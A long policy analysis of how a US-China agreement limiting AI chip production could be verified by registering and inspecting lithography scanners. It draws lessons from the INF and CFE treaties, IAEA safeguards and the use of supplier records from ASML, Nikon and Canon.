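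One remedy would be to cap the number of scanners in exempt areas and assume that they all print AI processors full-time. Suppose, for illustration, that the agreement allowed each country ten such scanners. At 12,000 wafers per scanner per year, the conservative figure used earlier, each country would have to subtract 120,000 wafers from its annual allowance. A country could then keep a fab secret in exchange for a known reduction in its allowance. Inspectors would still have to check that no more scanners went in, perhaps by monitoring the entrances.

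### Equal quotas for missile sites

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union also had roughly four times as many missile sites as the United States, the same ratio as in the earlier example of State A and State B.

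The negotiators used two different rules. In the first months, each country could inspect all the missile bases and support sites that the other had declared, so the Soviet Union received far more inspections. After that, the two countries had equal quotas for short-notice inspections:

- 20 a year for the first three years
- 15 a year for the next five
- 10 a year for the last five

With around 130 Soviet sites and 30 American ones, a quota of 20 covered about 15 percent of the Soviet sites and two-thirds of the American ones. Washington could tolerate this because the treaty required both countries to destroy every missile of the banned types. After the deadline, a single missile at any site would prove a violation, so inspectors didn't need to establish the total. Under an AI agreement, scanners would stay in use, so finding one in a fab would not by itself prove a violation.

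The initial full inspection would carry over better. Inspectors could visit every declared fab once to record serial numbers, then move to a smaller annual quota. The first round would give both countries a complete baseline and place a temporary extra burden on the country with more fabs.

Soviet inspectors also needed access to Western Europe, where some American missiles were based. The United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany to allow these inspections. The treaty also barred each side from using more than half its annual inspection quota in any one host country. This is a useful precedent for inspecting production in allied countries, but the missiles belonged to the American armed forces, whereas TSMC owns its scanners in Taiwan. Beijing would also object to treating Taiwan as a host country.

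### One factory gate each

The INF Treaty also allowed each country to post up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. American inspectors went to the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a first stage that looked much like that of the banned SS-20. They had to make sure that no SS-20s were leaving among the SS-25s.

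The United States had no factory that posed the same problem, so the treaty let Soviet inspectors watch a plant in Magna, Utah, where Hercules had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Each side had the same formal right to monitor a plant gate, but the Americans had much more to learn at the gate they watched. The United States gave up little by granting Moscow this formal equality.

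In March 1990 the Soviets moved missiles out of Votkinsk before the two governments had agreed on how a new American X-ray machine should image them. Negotiators resolved the dispute, and inspections continued until 2001, when the treaty's 13-year inspection period ended. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Because inspections had ended years before the accusation, the case does not show whether they would have exposed the missile.

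Monitoring factory gates may be the part of the INF precedent most useful for scanners. American inspectors could count the machines leaving a declared Chinese workshop without seeing how engineers build them. China would want to monitor a gate in return, and one candidate is ASML's plant in San Diego, which makes light sources for its EUV machines. Chinese inspectors would learn much less there than American inspectors would learn in China, as was the case for Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah. China would have to decide whether formal equality made up for that difference.

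Counting scanners at the factory gate would be harder than counting missile stages at Votkinsk. A missile stage leaves the factory as one long object, while a scanner leaves in many crates, as do spare parts. A builder could also send modules from several workshops and assemble the scanner inside a fab. Inspectors might have to follow one large component, such as the projection lens, from the workshop to the fab.

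### Proportional quotas for tanks and artillery

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) had to cover countries as different as the Soviet Union and Luxembourg. Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also limited combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

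The treaty based each country's inspection quota on its number of "objects of verification", mainly military units and storage sites with equipment the treaty limited, rather than giving every member the same quota. After the first few years, a country had to accept yearly inspections equal to 15 percent of its number of objects. A country with 400 objects would receive 60 inspections a year, and one with 40 would receive six. A base that housed several units counted as several objects, so a government could not reduce its quota by moving units onto the same base.

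Negotiators of a scanner agreement would face a similar choice between counting fabs and counting production lines. If every fab counted once, a site with 60 advanced scanners would receive no more inspections than one with three. Counting every ten immersion or EUV machines as one object, for example, would make inspections more proportional to capacity.

The treaty's early history also shows how a government can exploit a proportional rule. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. It declared far fewer objects of verification than Western governments had expected, which reduced the number of inspections it had to accept. It then claimed that the equipment of some army units was exempt because it had transferred those units to the navy and other forces. The other signatories rejected this claim,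 and the Soviet Union gave way on it in 1991.

A scanner agreement confined to American and Chinese soil would leave out machines elsewhere, much as the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe left out Soviet equipment east of the Urals. American companies would not need to move machines out of the covered area, because most of their AI processors already come from Taiwan. Transfers between owners could also cause problems, for example if a chipmaker assigned a production line to its country's military.

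The CFE Treaty also allowed challenge inspections of undeclared areas, with a smaller quota for each country. A government could refuse a challenge but then had to offer reasonable assurance that the area contained none of the equipment the treaty limited. Inspectors at declared sites had no general right to enter spaces with doors less than two metres wide, since a tank would not fit through. A similar rule could keep inspectors out of fab offices and computer rooms, though scanner parts would fit through smaller openings than a tank.

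The signatories destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment in the first three years. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 during a dispute over NATO's expansion and Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, and it withdrew in 2023. The proportional quotas had worked for over a decade, but they did not prevent Russia from leaving once it no longer considered the agreement worthwhile.

### Running and retired reactors

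In 1997 the United States and Russia made an agreement on the reactors that had produced plutonium for their nuclear weapons. All 14 US reactors were already shut down. Russia had shut down ten and was still running three in Siberia, partly because nearby towns depended on them for heat and electricity.

The agreement gave each country the right to visit the other's closed reactors and check that they stayed closed. Russia also promised not to use new plutonium from its three running reactors in weapons, and it allowed American monitors to check that plutonium in storage. The United States had no equivalent material to inspect, so Russia had the heavier burden even though the basic rule was mutual.

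The original plan was to modify the three reactors by 2000 so that they would stop making weapons-grade plutonium. This proved impractical, and in 2003 the two governments agreed to replace them with coal-fired power plants, largely at American expense. Russia closed two of the reactors in 2008 and the last in 2010. The delay suggests that inspection alone could not end plutonium production while thousands of people needed the reactors' heat.

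Scanner inspections could follow the agreement's example by setting duties according to what each machine is doing. An idle or stored scanner might need only a seal and an annual visit, while a running one would need a wafer counter. The same rule would apply in both countries but would require more of the one with more machines running. A seal gives less assurance on a scanner than on a closed reactor, though. Restarting a reactor that has been shut for years would take long and conspicuous work, while a fab could return a well-maintained scanner to service much sooner.

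### How far the comparisons hold

None of these agreements limited a technology as commercially important to its parties as AI chips are to the United States and China, which are competing hard to lead in them. Argentina and Brazil were both giving up the option of making nuclear weapons. Doyle concludes that they could cooperate because neither had ever seen the other as an overriding threat. They had also settled a long dispute over river dams and replaced their military governments with civilian ones. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018) likewise describes the nuclear settlement as part of a broader regional peace.

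Two ABACC directors whom Dunlap interviewed in 2014 disagreed about whether other rivals could copy it. Orpet Peixoto of Brazil thought parts of the system could work even in the Middle East. Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina was more doubtful, because Argentine and Brazilian engineers had come to trust each other before their political leaders did. American and Chinese chip engineers have also had plenty of contact, but export controls now restrict much of their cooperation.

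Dunlap adds that an ABACC-style agency is unlikely to suit two rivals when only one has nuclear weapons. The gap in scanners is narrower, since China can already make AI processors without EUV, but it could cause a similar problem. China might see a limit on scanners as a way to freeze its disadvantage, whatever the inspection rules. A stronger party will sometimes accept deeper cuts, as the Soviet Union did under the CFE Treaty, but its alliance was collapsing and its economy was failing at the time.

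Counting was also easier under the missile and tank agreements. A missile either belonged to a banned type or did not, and every tank counted the same. But a scanner's importance depends on its speed, its accuracy and what the fab prints with it, all of which can change after inspectors leave. ABACC is the better model for scanners because its inspectors measure material in working plants and return to check that nobody has altered the plants' design.

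The other large difference is the role of foreign suppliers. Argentina and Brazil bought power reactors abroad, but they built the enrichment plants that worried their neighbours themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union made their own missiles, so neither could check the other's count against a foreign manufacturer's sales records. Inspectors of imported scanners would have ASML's and Nikon's records, a considerable advantage over the INF inspectors, but they would need the cooperation of companies and governments outside the agreement.

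Outside suppliers influenced the South American case. Doyle reports that ABACC's inspections alone did not persuade the United States, Canada and Germany to lift their export controls, which gave Argentina and Brazil a reason to accept IAEA inspections as well. The Netherlands and Japan might have similar leverage over China while it needs their machines and parts. They would have less leverage over the United States, because American export controls already shape what ASML can sell.

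Looking only at signed agreements also biases the sample, because the conflict between monitoring and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe prevents many others. These five cases show which compromises are possible between unequal parties, but not how often rivals like the United States and China would reach one.

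## Should inspection follow imported machines or cover every machine in the country?

Two governments have to decide which machines to inspect before they can agree how many fabs to visit. They could limit inspections to imported scanners, which the makers' records already list, or include every scanner in the country, whoever built it. Nuclear inspectors have worked under both kinds of rule. Item-specific safeguards apply only to listed plants and materials, usually imported ones, while full-scope safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use in a country, whatever its origin.

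### The two nuclear models

The IAEA began applying item-specific safeguards in the early 1960s (Eltayb and Tsvetkov, *Past, Current Status and the Future of Safeguards Implementation under INFCIRC/66/Rev.2*, 2023). The main rules are in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (INFCIRC/66, 1968). A country that buys a reactor or fuel promises not to use it for any military purpose, and inspectors check that it keeps that promise. Plants the country builds itself are not covered unless it volunteers them.

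The rules extend well beyond the supplied item itself. If a country loads its own uranium into a supplied reactor, it must account for the plutonium that comes out and for any further material it makes with that plutonium. A plant can also count as supplied if a substantial part of it came from abroad.

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), or INFCIRC/153, sets out the full-scope model that the IAEA drew up for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The model covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on a country's territory or under its control elsewhere, and the IAEA keeps one inventory of it, "irrespective of its origin". Uranium ore and small quantities are excluded. A country may also withdraw material for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine fuel, if it tells the IAEA how much.

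### Which scanners each model would reach

Applied to scanners, the two models would differ little in the United States and a great deal in China:

| | Imported machines only | Full scope |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners in US production fabs | Practically all | All |
| Machines that American start-ups build | None | All above an agreed threshold |
| Imported scanners in China | All | All |
| Scanners that Chinese companies build | None | All above the same threshold |
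| Workshops that build scanners | No access | Access in both countries |
| A home-built scanner in a secret fab | No violation | A violation |

In 2026, an imports-only rule would still cover about 98 percent of China's immersion machines, since the country has about 343 imported ones and perhaps eight home-built ones. The home-built count is uncertain. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines, but a day earlier The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) had described the deliveries as planned. Under an imports-only rule, inspectors would have no right to check which report was correct.

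The gap would widen as China built more. Suppose, for example, that China meets its target of 20 machines in 2027 and then raises output by 20 machines a year. Suppose also that it keeps its 343 imported machines but buys no more, and that each home-built machine has a fifth of an ASML machine's capacity.

| End of year | Home-built immersion machines | Share of fleet by number | Share by capacity |
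|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2027 | 28 | 8% | 2% |
| 2028 | 68 | 17% | 4% |
| 2029 | 128 | 27% | 7% |
| 2030 | 208 | 38% | 11% |

This growth is faster than the AI Futures Project expects. In 2030, the seemingly modest share by capacity would equal about 42 ASML machines, several times as many as Huawei's 2026 target would need.

Negotiators could delay the problem by borrowing the nuclear rule on products and applying the agreement to any wafer that an imported scanner had exposed even once. If McGuire is right that all-Chinese fabs cannot get below 90 nm, this rule would cover every AI processor made in China today. It would stop working once a fab could run an all-Chinese production line. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on the fab's own records of which machines had processed each wafer.

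### India's two lists

For decades, India had some reactors under international inspection and others that were not. The IAEA has inspected there since 1969 under INFCIRC/66-type agreements. By early 2006, India had four reactors under safeguards: two at Tarapur that the United States had supplied and two in Rajasthan built with Canadian help. Russia was supplying two more at Kudankulam. Most of the reactors India had built for itself were not under safeguards.

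Every year the IAEA concluded that the listed items had stayed in peaceful use. India still built a nuclear arsenal through the rest of its programme, which the inspectors had not been asked to check. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied under a promise of peaceful use but without IAEA inspections. Similarly, ASML did not require access for American inspectors when it sold the scanners already in China, so even an imports-only rule would need new consent from China.

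India later agreed to open more plants because it wanted foreign reactors and fuel. The main nuclear exporters normally require full-scope safeguards before they sell. Ramachandran argued in the Indian journal *Strategic Analysis* that India could instead negotiate an INFCIRC/66-type agreement without compromising its strategic programmes. This is roughly what happened. Under a 2006 plan agreed with Washington, whose text Outlook India published, India offered 14 power reactors for inspection by 2014: the four at Tarapur and Rajasthan, the two at Kudankulam and eight domestic ones.

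According to the US Congressional Research Service, the plan excluded eight of India's own power reactors, its enrichment plants, most of its reprocessing and its military reactors. It therefore covered all the imported power reactors but only half of the 16 domestic ones.

India chose which of its nuclear plants would be inspected. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) called the choice "solely an Indian determination" and explained that purely civilian plants were hard to separate because the country's weapons work had grown out of its power programme. The resulting *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (IAEA, 2009) lists the inspected plants in an annex. India also accepted an additional protocol, the document through which the IAEA normally gains wider access. According to the IAEA (2009), India's version contains only the provisions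 of the standard text that India had agreed to, such as those on supplying certain information and giving inspectors visas.

Critics of the US-India nuclear deal objected that importing uranium for the inspected reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons. Inspecting only imported scanners could allow a similar substitution. A Chinese chipmaker could print phone chips on inspected ASML machines and move its AI processors to Chinese-built machines that inspectors had no right to see.

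### Russian centrifuges in China

China's uranium enrichment shows how quickly domestic plants can outgrow imported ones. In the early 1990s China's own centrifuges were not working well, so it bought Russian ones. Four Russian-supplied plants, three at Hanzhong and one at Lanzhou, opened between 1997 and 2013 (Hui Zhang, *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, 2015).

As a nuclear power, China did not have to accept inspections. It offered the first three Russian-supplied plants for inspection, two at Hanzhong and one at Lanzhou. Chinese nuclear experts told Zhang that the IAEA was short of money and chose only the two at Hanzhong. The agency inspected those two under an agreement with China and Russia. Zhang does not list the fourth Russian-supplied plant, or any domestic one, as inspected.

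Meanwhile, China was learning to build its own centrifuges. It produced its first modern machine in 2002, probably based on the Russian design, and opened a demonstration plant at Lanzhou in 2010. By 2015, plants with Chinese-built centrifuges had two-thirds of the country's civilian capacity. They also appeared to get about 40 percent more enrichment per square metre of floor than the first Russian-supplied plants. *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023* (Zhang, 2023) reports that total capacity had reached about 11 million separative work units (SWU) a year. An SWU measures the effort needed to enrich uranium.

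The percentages below are calculated from Zhang's estimates:

| Year | Civilian centrifuge capacity, million SWU a year | Russian-supplied | Inspected by the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1.0 | 100% | 50% |
| 2015 | 4.5 | 33% | 11% |
| 2023 | about 11 | 14% | under 5%, if the IAEA had added no plants |

Scanners may not follow the same pattern, because they are harder to build than centrifuges, and China had been researching centrifuges since 1958. The uninspected plants also mattered less than uninspected scanners would, because China already had nuclear weapons and no agreement capped its enrichment.

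Zhang's work also shows how much outsiders can misjudge what they don't inspect. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, put China's Russian-supplied capacity in 2014 at 1.5 million SWU a year, the same figure as Zhang's. For the domestic plants, it estimated 0.7 million and Zhang estimated about 3 million. China publishes no official figures, so Zhang worked partly from the roof areas of enrichment halls in satellite images. That method would be less useful for scanners, because two fabs with the same roof area can hold very different machines.

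### A register of every scanner

A full-scope agreement would need a list of machines that did not depend on foreign sales records. The following scheme illustrates how the IAEA's rules could be adapted to scanners.

Each country would begin with a baseline declaration. The IAEA gives a country until 30 days after the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. Fabs know what machines they own, so a similar deadline might be workable. For each scanner, the register would record:

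- the maker, model and serial number
- the owner, the fab and the machine's position on the floor
- whether the machine is running, idle or in storage
- the serial numbers of its projection lens, light source and wafer stage
- any upgrades since delivery

Domestically built machines may have no consistent serial numbers, or none that an outsider could check. Inspectors could attach a tamper-evident tag to each one during a first visit.

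After that, the two countries would report changes every month and inspectors would balance the books, as the IAEA does for uranium:

Missing machines = (last count + imported + built − exported − scrapped) − machines found

Suppose a country had 400 scanners at the last count, then imported 30, built 20, exported four and scrapped six. Inspectors should find 440. If they found 438, they would ask about the missing two. Nuclear inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies because nobody can measure uranium perfectly, but scanners can be counted exactly, so even one missing machine would need an explanation.

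Most terms in the formula can be checked against outside sources. The makers' records cover imports, and a receiving country can confirm an export. The number of machines built domestically is harder to verify, because it comes only from the country under inspection.

Defining the covered machines by performance would keep the list manageable. The IAEA exempts small quantities of nuclear material, and a scanner register could exempt machines too coarse to print AI processors, such as AMIES's packaging steppers. If the register copied the IAEA's wording on activities under a country's control elsewhere, it would cover Intel's fabs in Ireland but not TSMC's in Taiwan.

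### Checks on makers, parts and scrap

Inspectors would have to visit the makers' factories to check how many scanners were built. INFCIRC/153 lets a country draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves. In a scanner factory, they could count projection lenses. If a maker received 30 lenses in a year, shipped 20 scanners, sent three lenses to fabs as spares and had five in its storeroom, two would be missing.

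The lens is the best part to follow because scanners need very good lenses, which few companies can make. A lens with a numerical aperture above 1 is useful only in an immersion machine, which gives negotiators a clear threshold. Light sources are harder to define. Eye surgeons use lasers with the same 193 nm wavelength as immersion scanners, so a rule would also have to specify power and other properties. It could define wafer stages by how accurately they position a wafer.

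SMEE already claims that more than 90 percent of the key components in its chip-printing machines are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Aishengna's immersion machine still uses many Japanese parts. If its share of Chinese components reaches the same level, inspectors will have to count lenses at Chinese optics factories, and China will have to open more sites to inspection.

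Scrapped machines need a rule as strict as the one for nuclear material, which leaves safeguards only when it has been used up or when nobody could practicably recover it. A scanner would stay on the register while it sat unplugged in crates, and would leave only after inspectors had seen its lens destroyed. If a fab took the lens out to reuse it, the lens would stay on the register under its own number, so that inspectors could recognise a Zeiss lens from an old ASML machine inside a Chinese scanner.

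Second-hand sales could follow a rule in INFCIRC/66 that bars safeguarded material from leaving a country until the IAEA knows what will happen to it at its destination. An American fab that sold an old scanner to a foreign broker would remain responsible for it until the final buyer confirmed delivery. Without such a rule, a hidden fab could buy scanners from dealers in countries outside the agreement.

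Upgrades would have to go on the register too. Draft rules from the UK government (2026) would make nuclear operators declare a change in a plant's purpose or capacity as soon as they decide on it, and submit the final design at least 200 days before the work starts. Fabs adjust their equipment too often for that, so a monthly report of any new lens, stage, light source or alignment sensor would be more practical.

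A maker could also build a sealed exposure counter into each new scanner. Nuclear engineers call this safeguards by design. Whitlock (2024) describes it as voluntary cooperation from the start of planning that makes later inspections easier but does not replace the legal duty to report a design. Chinese makers are still developing their machines, so they could add a counter more easily now than after they had sold hundreds.

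### When a prototype becomes a scanner

A laboratory experiment can turn into a production machine gradually, and a register needs a point at which it must appear. Three obvious candidates would treat current Chinese projects very differently:

| Threshold | Shenzhen EUV prototype | Langdao Silex's EUV light source | Aishengna's immersion machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| It produces light | Covered since 2025 | Covered | Covered |
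| It exposes its first wafer | Not covered as of August 2026 | Not covered | Covered |
| It exceeds 10 wafers an hour | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered; speed unpublished |

EUV light is the earliest sign of a scanner, but it is a poor way to define one. University laboratories make EUV light for research, and Li's report on Langdao Silex concerns a light source without a scanner. A rule that counted every EUV light source as a scanner would fill the register with equipment that cannot print anything.

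The first exposed wafer is a clearer trigger for reporting, but it comes late and leaves no trace outside the building. Under this rule, the managers of the Shenzhen prototype would still not have to file a report. They could also delay reporting by testing the machine on something other than a wafer.

Throughput, the number of wafers an hour, comes closest to measuring what matters for an AI agreement. But inspectors can measure it only on a machine they already know about, and a country could run many slow machines. Suppose 20 immersion prototypes each ran at nine wafers an hour, just under the limit, with 70 percent utilisation and 100 exposures per finished wafer. Together they would make about 11,000 wafers a year, enough for 66,000 accelerators on the earlier assumptions about yield.

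INFCIRC/66 deals with a similar loophole for small reactors. It exempts the plutonium from reactors of less than 3 megawatts, but only while a country's exempt reactors total no more than 6 megawatts. A scanner agreement could likewise cap the combined speed of all exempt prototypes. The cap would have to be lower for EUV, which needs fewer exposures per wafer.

### The duty to report early

Nuclear rules were changed to require earlier reporting after a late deadline proved too weak. Countries once did not have to submit a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA adopted a stricter rule, Modified Code 3.1, in the 1990s, but Iran was still following the old one in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Iran could therefore reply that it did not yet owe the IAEA a report.

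Modified Code 3.1 requires a government to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, reports that the IAEA found Iran in breach after Iran broke ground on a reactor near Darkhovin without telling inspectors. The code did not stop Iran from starting work, but it let the IAEA call the failure to report a violation years before the reactor could run.

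An agreement on scanners could combine early notice with lighter duties for machines that are far from production. For example:

1. When a company or laboratory decides to build a scanner, its government gives notice of the site and the type of light.
2. When the light source, optics and stage first run together, the machine gets a serial number and inspectors visit once.
3. When it exposes its first wafer, inspectors fit a sealed counter and return every year.
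4. When it enters a production fab, or the country's prototypes together pass the speed cap, it becomes subject to the same inspections as any other scanner.

These steps resemble those in INFCIRC/153, which exempts ore, requires simple reports on trade in partly processed uranium, and requires full accounting only once the material is pure enough to enrich. The Shenzhen prototype would probably be at step 2. Langdao Silex's light source would need no entry until someone began building a scanner around it.

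The same rule would bind American start-ups. Substrate would have to give notice of each X-ray machine and eventually admit Chinese inspectors to its fabs. xLight's light source would go on the register as a new part once an ASML machine began using it. The United States already imposes such duties on private companies under its IAEA agreement. The Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear licensees to report certain modifications at least 180 days before starting them. Congress would probably have to pass a similar law for chip equipment, and start-ups could object that Chinese engineers might learn enough from a visit to copy their technology.

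Early notice would require the United States to give up less secrecy than China. Substrate and xLight advertise their plans to investors, while China has treated the Shenzhen laboratory as a state secret. But the project's existence is already public, so a notice would mainly reveal the location and stage of the work, which may still be the details Beijing most wants to protect.

### Would full scope be unfair to China?

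Chinese negotiators could correctly object that full scope would burden China more, even though the wording is the same for both countries. Almost everything it adds to an imports-only rule is in China, including the home-built scanners, the workshops, the optics factories and the prototype, while in the United States it adds only a couple of start-ups.

The narrower rule is also lopsided. It would open nearly the whole American fleet to Chinese inspectors, while the share of the Chinese fleet open to American inspectors shrank every year. It would also reward China for replacing inspected machines with home-built ones. That reward could well change which chips China prints on its home-built scanners, though it might not change how many it builds, since export controls and the 50 percent rule on domestic equipment already push it to build as many as it can.

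American sceptics could object that a full-scope agreement would not cover every machine in practice, because a government that wants to hide a scanner will leave it off the register. Iraq had a full-scope nuclear agreement in the 1980s and still ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA has since argued that it must be able to give assurance about undeclared as well as declared material. A scanner register would need challenge inspections for the same reason. These would work better under full scope, because a domestically built scanner found in an unlisted building would not violate an imports-only agreement.

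Beijing might accept an imports-only rule first and promise to widen it later. India's experience shows the risk of relying on such a promise, because India decided which plants to add and when. Negotiators could instead write a threshold into the original agreement, for instance by extending inspection to home-built scanners once they reached 5 percent of either country's capacity. But inspectors would need access to China's home-built machines to know whether it had reached the threshold, and the compromise was meant to postpone that access.

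Registering every machine from the start looks better, even if inspectors rarely visited the workshops at first. In 2026, China would have to add perhaps eight immersion machines and its older dry scanners to the list. If registration were delayed until 2030, it would have to add about 200 immersion machines, on the growth assumed earlier, and inspectors would have no record of how many had been built before they arrived.

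## What could the Netherlands and Japan do as supplier states?

A register of US and Chinese scanners would need evidence from outside both countries. For imported machines, most of that evidence is in the Netherlands and Japan. ASML, Nikon and Canon know which machines they sold and often what has happened to them since, and the Dutch and Japanese governments license exports and some repairs. The Netherlands and Japan could help verify an agreement without signing it. But China has reasons to doubt their impartiality, and a bill in the US Congress could soon force ASML's engineers out of Chinese fabs.

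### What the makers know

A maker collects information about a scanner for as long as it looks after it. Six kinds of record could help an inspector:

| Record | What an inspector could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery papers | Model, buyer and first location | Nothing about later moves or sales |
| Serial numbers of the machine and its main parts | Whether a lens or stage has moved to another machine | Only the maker's own parts |
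| Service reports | Where the machine was on a given date, and its condition | They stop if the fab hires someone else |
| Remote diagnostics | Whether the machine is running, and roughly how much | The fab can disconnect the link |
| Spare-parts orders | Signs of heavy use | Fabs can buy second-hand parts |
| Software and upgrade licences | Which improvements the maker has switched on | The fab may have altered the software |

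Service reports may be the most useful, because engineers visit the machines more often than any inspection agency is likely to. If each of the 343 immersion machines delivered to China still runs and needs specialist maintenance every six months, the fleet requires about 690 visits a year, or 13 a week.

ASML's engineers go where the fab asks them to and have no reason to ask what the wafers are for. If they reported everything they saw, fabs would have a motive to hire other engineers. An agreement could instead ask ASML to report only the machine's serial number and the date and site of each visit, which would confirm where the machine was without revealing how the fab used it.

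Remote diagnostics would be more contentious. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Chinese officials would therefore be wary of any foreign data link to a scanner, and might prefer a counter that inspectors read on site.

ASML matters most because it dominates immersion and makes all EUV machines. Nikon has fewer immersion machines to account for, but the American bill covers its NSR-S631E as well as ASML's NXT:2000i class, according to Tom's Hardware. Canon sells no immersion machines, so its records would mainly help with older fabs and packaging lines. But it does sell a nanoimprint machine, which it advertises for 5 nm-class chips. That machine stamps a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it, so an agreement that covered only projection machines would miss it.

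Companies in other countries also have some of the relevant records. Zeiss makes ASML's projection lenses in Germany, so tracing a lens from a dismantled scanner might require German help.

### What the governments know and may share

Government records are less complete than the makers' own. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company now needs Dutch rather than American licences to ship the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Netherlands already required licences for newer immersion models. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that about 91 of China's NXT:1980i machines arrived before 2024, before the Dutch requirement covered that model. ASML may therefore be the only one with their full history.

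EU law requires exporters to keep records of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, for at least five years. China's immersion fleet includes machines delivered as early as 2012, so the parties to an agreement would have to ask the makers to preserve older files.

The Netherlands also controls some repairs. Sterling reported for Reuters in September 2024 that ASML needs a licence to send Chinese customers spare parts and software updates for machines now under export restrictions. These licence applications should give Dutch officials some idea of which restricted machines are still in use.

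Japan's economy ministry, METI, issued its export controls on chipmaking equipment in May 2023 and put them into force that July, according to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation by the Washington think tank CSIS. The rules require licences for equipment that uses certain technologies or exceeds certain performance thresholds. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune notes that they apply to all countries, with procedures that vary by country group. METI should therefore know something about exports to American fabs as well as Chinese ones.

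Neither government can simply pass its files to foreign inspectors, because officials collect this information for licensing, and both Dutch and Japanese law require them to protect commercial secrets. The Dutch foreign ministry publishes a list of dual-use licences (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025), but Reuters reported in January 2025 that the government had left most of ASML's sales to China out of its published dual-use figures.

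The United States and China could remove much of the legal difficulty by each requiring their fabs to let suppliers release a short, agreed record of every machine. China's approval would matter in any case, because its Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without permission. The law might not apply to an inspection body, but a fab would want Beijing to confirm that before sharing its service logs.

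Each country and its suppliers should submit their lists at the same time, under seal, to a joint commission. If China saw ASML's list before writing its own declaration, it could leave out any machines that ASML had lost track of. The commission could reveal only the entries that did not match, which would keep most commercial information private.

### Machines missing from the records

Japan is a likely source of used machines that their makers have lost track of. Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting's *従来型半導体のサプライチェーン強靭化に向けた製造装置市場等の調査* (2024), a survey for METI, reports that many Japanese factories making older kinds of chips have run the same equipment for years. When such a factory closes or modernises, a dealer can buy its Nikon and Canon scanners. Japan could require dealers to report the serial number and destination of every scanner they export, including those too old to need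 a licence.

Third-party servicing would make the records less useful every year. Suppose ASML started out servicing all 343 immersion machines in China and lost 10 percent of the remaining machines each year. After five years it would be servicing about 203. The original delivery records would still list the other 140, but ASML would no longer know where they were.

Supplier records do not include Chinese-built scanners. In South China Morning Post's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026), analysts play down the commercial danger from these machines. A scanner too weak to win ASML's customers can still matter to an inspector, because a government could run it at a loss.

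Japan could provide indirect evidence about home-built machines through its sales of components and photoresist. Its companies dominate the supply of photoresist, and Domino Theory, an Asian news site, reports that China still relies on Japan for it. The 20 hidden immersion machines in the earlier example would make about 34 million exposures a year and use about 68,000 litres of photoresist, assuming 2 millilitres per exposure. Photoresist usually keeps for only months, so a hidden fab could not rely on a stockpile for long.

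METI could compare photoresist deliveries with the number of exposures that Chinese fabs declared. This would be a rough check, because twenty machines are only 6 percent of the imported immersion fleet and fabs could easily blame a difference of that size on waste or test wafers.

### Would China's machines fail without ASML?

Washington's debate over servicing is about limiting Chinese chipmaking, but the outcome would also affect inspectors. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) argues that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance its immersion machines need. It predicts that ending this work would significantly degrade China's fleet in a year, whereas continued servicing could extend a machine's life to 30 years. Without ASML's servicing, China would also have to divide its few skilled lithography engineers between keeping old machines running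 and developing new ones. The American Enterprise Institute adds that the existing fleet could run indefinitely with servicing and undermine every other restriction the institute proposes.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagreed at an event in November 2026. According to *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), he said that the maker knows a machine's true condition by servicing it. He predicted that if ASML left, others would immediately take over the work under another brand, and ASML would lose control of the machines. He said this had already happened to equipment from other companies, and that the fabs using it were still running.

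Fouquet may have had American companies in mind. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service restricted equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may. SMIC has kept making 7 nm chips despite the American ban. This only partly supports him, because the American companies make etching, deposition and measuring tools, and outside engineers may find it harder to maintain a scanner, which must stay aligned to within a few nanometres.

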